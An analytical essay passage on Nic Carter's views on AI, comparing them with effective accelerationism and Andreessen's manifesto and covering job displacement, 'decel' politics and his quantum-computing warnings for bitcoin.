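These views seem inconsistent. Carter objects to making banks report on their customers, so one might expect him to sympathise with a company that refused to help with mass surveillance. The designation also resembles something he has campaigned against. In 2023 he broke the story that regulators were quietly pressing banks to drop crypto companies, which he called Operation Choke Point 2.0. In 2026 the government openly pressed military contractors to drop an AI company. Anthropic's staff were also defying the state, whereas commissars worked for it.

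The two can be reconciled, because freedom of contract applies to buyers as well as sellers. A libertarian can think Anthropic a bad supplier and still think the government should have done no more than stop buying from it. Carter's posts, as the aggregator reports them, criticise the company without endorsing the designation. He may also see AI safety as a route to state control. The Takshashila Institution makes a version of this point, arguing that Anthropic helped persuade Washington that advanced AI was dangerous enough to need controls like those on nuclear weapons, and that Washington then concluded such a technology could not be left to a private company.

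A third possibility is that party loyalty had come to matter more to Carter than principle. In Reason's *Did Bitcoin Win the Election?* (2024), an interview recorded after Donald Trump's victory, he discussed an "enormous spiritual chasm between the right and the left" and the government's treatment of the betting site Polymarket. There too he was defending a private company against the government, but that government was a Democratic administration. Two posts are too few to decide between these explanations.

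A better test has since come up in the National Security Agency's efforts to slow AI research on encryption, which VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened to a secret regulatory regime. Someone who distrusts the state and wants fast AI should dislike those efforts for both reasons. But bitcoin owners prove their ownership with cryptographic signatures, so a crypto investor also has a reason to want the research kept quiet until programmers can fix any weaknesses. The aggregator Digg lists Carter in connection with the story, but that isn't enough to tell where he stands.

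### Jobs

The first June 2024 podcast, Galaxy Brains' *AI Will Displace Every Job w/ Nic Carter*, is the more informative of the two. Its producers write in the notes that he discussed how AI is "bigger and more disruptive than everyone believes". That claim is safer to attribute to him than the title's claim that AI will displace every job. The 76-minute episode also covers stablecoins, a conference in Austin and Carter's karate. The second podcast, *#1376 Nic Carter on Bitcoin Mining, Trump vs Biden, and AI*, adds almost nothing, since its producers list AI and energy consumption as topics without describing his views.

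Even that sets him apart from some other investors who want AI developed quickly. David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the idea of an AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy" (Fortune, 2026). In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) describes three views of what AI could do: hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually, or create new ones. George's view is far from the first, while Carter, if the title represents him fairly, holds an extreme version of it.

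Labour statistics to the end of 2025 offer little support for the strong prediction. American unemployment rose from 4.1% in June 2024 to 4.4% in December 2025, which has several possible causes. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived. However, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found an early warning in payroll records: since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. These studies are poor evidence against a prediction about every job, because AI models have improved a great deal since then and the prediction was undated.

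Someone can expect AI to displace workers on a mass scale and still want it soon. If machines do the work for less, the country as a whole is richer and could compensate the people who lose their jobs. Delay would also postpone any medical benefits from AI, and a foreign competitor might displace the same workers anyway.

The speed of job losses affects how much harm they do. If AI eliminated a tenth of American jobs, about 17 million, over 20 years, that would be 850,000 a year. About 4 million Americans turn 65 each year, so employers could make many of those cuts by not replacing retirees. If the same losses came over two years, they would total 8.5 million a year, and most of those people would be out of work.

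The energy argument is a poor guide to AI. When energy gets cheap, nearly every household gains, because nearly every household buys energy and few sell it. But AI could make labour cheap, and most households sell labour. They would gain as shoppers but could lose far more as workers, unless they owned shares in the machines or the government taxed those who did. Share ownership would suit Carter, an investor who believes in free enterprise, but people with no savings can't buy shares. Taxing the owners would require a larger state than Carter has ever said he wants.

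## Where Carter agrees with effective accelerationism and where not

Carter is not known to have called himself e/acc or used the word "decel", even in his signed essays on quantum computing from late 2025, which mention AI repeatedly. He posts on X often, so an example may still turn up. On current evidence, his views only resemble e/acc. How closely depends on which part of e/acc they are compared with, because the movement's founders combined a familiar case for free markets with an unusual theory about the purpose of the universe.

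### What e/acc's founders claim

A Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Beff Jezos was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. According to the diyhpl.us transcript *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he later recalled that the founders had bonded by mocking effective altruists, AI safety and a wider "hallmonitor complex" of people who want to control everyone else. So e/acc began as an attack on AI safety, whereas Carter came to AI from an argument about electricity.

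Verdon and a pseudonymous co-author, bayeslord, wrote the doctrine down that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It contains four claims, and a reader can accept some without the others:

- People should speed up technological progress and should not slow it.
- Markets steer technology better than governments do.
- Thermodynamics favours the growth of intelligence.
- Intelligence need not remain human, or even biological.

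Verdon and bayeslord draw on biology in their argument for markets. Under Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more within it. They infer that an economy with many competing experiments adapts faster than one under central direction, and that regulation does harm by reducing the variety. They add that no regulator can gather enough information to control anything so chaotic. The analogy is fair, but fitness in biology only means leaving descendants, and a product can spread while harming the people who buy it, as cigarettes did. Selection also works by eliminating failures, which is tolerable when a firm goes bankrupt but not when an experiment kills everyone, because no one is left to learn from it.

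The thermodynamic claim starts from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation: matter with an outside source of energy tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing the energy and giving it off as heat. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. Life, minds and markets are successive ways of doing this, in their view, and people should follow the "will of the universe". The exponential comes from a result in statistical physics, the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which says roughly this:

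probability of a process ÷ probability of its reverse = e^(entropy produced ÷ k)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces 10k of entropy is about 22,000 times as likely as the same process running backwards, which is why eggs don't unscramble. But the formula only compares a process with its own reversal, so it doesn't show that a future with more intelligence is more likely than one with less. Even if it did, we couldn't infer from that what anyone ought to do. A commenter on the *Notes* made this objection by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil.

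Verdon and bayeslord also write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". They think consciousness will have to move into machines to reach the stars, and they compare attachment to the human form with the belief that the sun goes round the earth. They aren't worried that the machines might be unconscious, because they expect conscious minds to outcompete "zombie" ones. They give no evidence for this, and if they are wrong, the future they want could contain no conscious beings.

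### Andreessen's version

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen popularised effective accelerationism's ideas about speed and markets. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Andreessen argues that central planners can never know what buyers and sellers know. He lists Beff Jezos first among his "patron saints", but he leaves out the thermodynamics, and in his version people remain the masters of the machines.

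Carter's energy abundance means pipelines, reactors and a bigger grid. Andreessen shares his enthusiasm for nuclear power but goes much further. He wants to raise everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then multiply it by 1,000. Americans use energy at a rate of about 9 kilowatts each. A thousand times that for 8 billion people is 72,000 terawatts, about 60% of the sunlight the earth absorbs. If it came from reactors, the waste heat would warm the planet by around 30°C. Perhaps he is exaggerating for effect, or thinking of the other planets he hopes people will settle.

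Carter also seems to disagree with Andreessen about jobs. Andreessen holds that a free market guarantees high employment at any level of technology, while Carter expects AI to be more disruptive than everyone believes.

### Carter compared claim by claim

| Claim | Verdon and bayeslord | Andreessen | Carter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should advance as fast as possible | Yes | Yes | Leans towards it (inferred) |
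| Markets steer technology better than governments | Yes | Yes | Yes for enterprise and money (stated); for AI (inferred) |
| Thermodynamics supplies a purpose | Yes | Not part of the manifesto | Unknown |
| Intelligence need not remain human | Yes | Technology should serve people | Probably disagrees (inferred) |
| An AI catastrophe is too unlikely to worry about | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

Carter has spoken in favour of AI development and mocked Anthropic's safety staff, but neither means he thinks companies should go as fast as they can. Someone who despises Anthropic's safety team could still want the company's models tested. Carter also doesn't apply his stated belief in free enterprise to the regulation of AI.

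Carter lists "God is in control" among his beliefs on his website. A Catholic can accept thermodynamics and think that God works through physical law, but would find it much harder to accept that physics supplies purpose, because Catholic teaching holds that purpose comes from God. Carter doesn't seem to have discussed e/acc's physics, but he would probably disagree with it on this point.

The evidence for Carter's view on human successors is a little better. His 2022 essay calls the Greens "anti-humanist", which makes sense as a criticism only if human welfare is the standard. Verdon and bayeslord also do badly by that standard, since anyone who thinks it wrong to make people poorer for the sake of an ecosystem can hardly think it right to replace them for the sake of entropy.

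Verdon puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at "zero or near zero", according to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Carter is less dismissive. In *Bitcoin and the Quantum Problem* (2025), he sets out the argument that even if a malevolent superintelligence is very unlikely, it could do so much damage that preventing it outweighs more ordinary concerns. He adds that such reasoning works best where the odds are known, as in poker, and doesn't say whether he accepts it for AI. In a footnote, he describes people who work full-time on preventing misaligned AI or stopping AI altogether as "very smart". Four months later, he compared Anthropic's safety staff to commissars. He may have changed his mind, or he may respect the researchers but dislike what companies do in their name.

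### What "decel" groups together

Andreessen describes "existential risk", "ESG" and "de-growth" as names for a single campaign against technology. The investor Joe Lonsdale presents e/acc as a counterforce to "the degrowth and doomer movements". The term "decel" likewise groups together people who disagree about nearly everything.

Margot Paez's case for degrowth is about energy and materials, so it would count against a data centre even if its AI were perfectly safe. Aronoff (2026) wants regulation because the lack of it harms the environment and public health. In *Trump's Rabid Refusal to Regulate AI Isn't Even Good for AI*, she argues that it hurts AI companies as well, which suggests she doesn't want the industry to shrink. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI may well kill everyone, but he also wants faster economic growth and more nuclear power, and he founded a think tank to repeal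 laws that hold growth back. Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of AI safety work, also supports growth, and started a $120 million fund in 2025 to speed it up.

An argument that the world can have plenty of clean energy answers Paez. It does nothing to Mowshowitz, who already agrees with it.

The word also implies that technology moves along a single line, so the only choice is to go faster or slower. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, rejects this in *My techno-optimism*. He expects technology to make the future vastly brighter, but he would speed up only some technologies. He thinks some protect people from the dangers of others, and that the profit motive won't automatically lead people to choose the protective ones.

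Accelerationists can reply that motives don't matter if the policies have the same effect. This is a good reply about moratoriums, because a county that refuses a data centre to protect its water delays AI just as much as one that refuses it for fear of extinction, and both kinds of voter may support the same moratorium. But other policies would satisfy only one of the groups. If governments required outside tests of each new model before release, many people who fear AI would be relieved, but degrowth advocates would still object to just as many data centres. A heavy tax on energy would please degrowth advocates but do little about a dangerous model whose owner could afford the tax.

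Delaying AI could also lead to more deaths. Andreessen calls it "a form of murder" to prevent the development of an AI that would have saved lives. In *what is up with e acc*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a contributor says that many in the movement regard slowing AI as equivalent to stalling penicillin. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, the threshold would be 0.75 points.

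The comparison with penicillin works only if Verdon's near-zero probability is right, or if delay wouldn't make AI any safer. The second is the better argument, because a pause that only some countries observed might let less careful countries take the lead.

### Carter's warnings about quantum computers

Carter takes improbable disasters seriously when bitcoin is at stake. People spend bitcoin by signing with a private key, a secret number from which software can easily calculate a public key. Reversing that calculation would take an ordinary computer about 2^128 steps, but in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could do it quickly. Nobody has built one large and reliable enough, but Carter argues that someone could by 2035.

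In a shorter essay, *Bitcoin developers are sleepwalking towards collapse*, he explains why that means starting now. At the time, 6.7 million bitcoins, worth $604 billion, were vulnerable because their public keys were exposed. Two earlier, much simpler software upgrades took two and three years. After an upgrade, owners would need time to move their coins, and the community would have to decide whether to freeze 1.7 million coins whose owners have probably lost the keys. Carter estimates that the whole process would take most of a decade. He asks developers what chance of a complete wipeout they would accept, and compares precaution to insuring a house against a flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any year, or nearly 10% over ten years.

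Andreessen calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral". In a December 2025 post, however, Carter praised bitcoin's usual philosophy of being "proactive and paranoid" and complained that influential developers had abandoned it. ForkLog's *Quantum Threat to Bitcoin's Value* reproduces the post.

Later research has strengthened his case. He wrote that quantum computers were about 1,000 times too small. In 2026 Bankless reported that a Google paper had cut the hardware requirement roughly twentyfold, and that researchers at Oratomic and Caltech thought 10,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) might be enough with a different design. The largest existing array of that type had 6,000. Comparing those counts understates the remaining work, because the qubits also have to work together for a long time without too many errors.

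Carter sits on the board of Project11, a startup that works on protecting cryptocurrencies from quantum computers, and Castle Island has invested in it. He also disclosed holdings in bitcoin and in a fund of quantum-computing shares. His warnings are good for Project11's business but could lower the price of bitcoin.

The reasoning resembles the case for worrying about AI, a comparison Carter makes at the start of the longer essay. In both cases the technology is not yet powerful enough to do the damage, experts disagree about when it will be, and the loss could be total. Carter also cites language models, which improved faster than the field expected, as evidence that technology can surprise people.

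The quantum threat to bitcoin differs from the threat of AI doom in important ways, though. Cryptographers know exactly what Shor's algorithm breaks, and they already have replacement signatures, although these take up more space. Carter describes AI's capabilities as "unknown and potentially unbounded", and nobody has an equally well-understood remedy for an AI that pursues the wrong goals. He wants bitcoin to adapt and doesn't ask anyone to stop building quantum computers, a position an accelerationist can support, whereas many people who fear AI doom want developers to slow down. The stakes are also lower, because bitcoin's failure would cost its owners money but wouldn't kill them.

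Carter can therefore support quantum precautions and still oppose an AI slowdown because it would sacrifice too much or wouldn't work. But it would be inconsistent for him to oppose a slowdown merely because the danger is improbable or the dangerous machine doesn't exist yet.

His essay also gives bitcoin owners a reason to be wary of fast AI. He expects AI to speed up quantum research, partly by helping to correct errors, which would leave bitcoin less time to upgrade. He thinks it possible that 2027 will bring both a code-breaking quantum computer and artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Carter doesn't discuss whether slower AI would help.

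The quantum essays also fit badly with e/acc's view of markets. Verdon and bayeslord expect decentralised systems to adapt better than centrally controlled ones. Carter points out that banks, governments and software companies can order an upgrade, while bitcoin has managed only two since 2017 because nobody can give the order. If bitcoin's users fail to organise an upgrade in time, he would prefer the American government to take the vulnerable coins, or authorise a company to do it, before China can. He calls this a "strange fantasy", and it is hard to reconcile with his belief in Lockean property rights.

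### Where e/acc stands in 2026

Accelerationists had reason to be disappointed with Donald Trump before 2026. In 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, Emanuel Maiberg argued that investors such as Andreessen had backed a president who hurt technology companies with tariffs and set off a brain drain. His complaint was about trade and talent rather than AI rules.

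In June 2026, after the administration had put export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model, executives at leading AI companies told Politico that this improvised oversight did more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed (Constantin, 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*). Verdon and bayeslord would recognise the problem, but the executives wanted formal regulation to fix it.

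By September the administration sounded accelerationist again. It was casting effective altruists as the enemy, according to *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026). *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Trump rejected an international slowdown despite warnings from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. But 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, according to a Politico poll that Forlini cites.

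The people Verdon and his friends had mocked on Twitter were now official targets, but that didn't mean e/acc had won. A commenter on LessWrong's *the slow death of the accelerationist* argues that e/acc got the unregulated technology industry it wanted, and asks whether the movement was ever more than a demand for one. The June controls suggest that the industry isn't quite unregulated.

The administration's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism", does not draw on thermodynamics. Verdon and bayeslord treat states as one more kind of organism competing for resources, with no reason to prefer any particular one. Carter ties energy to national sovereignty, and his greatest fear in the quantum essay is that China will get a quantum computer first. His preference for a particular state puts him closer to the administration than to e/acc's founders.
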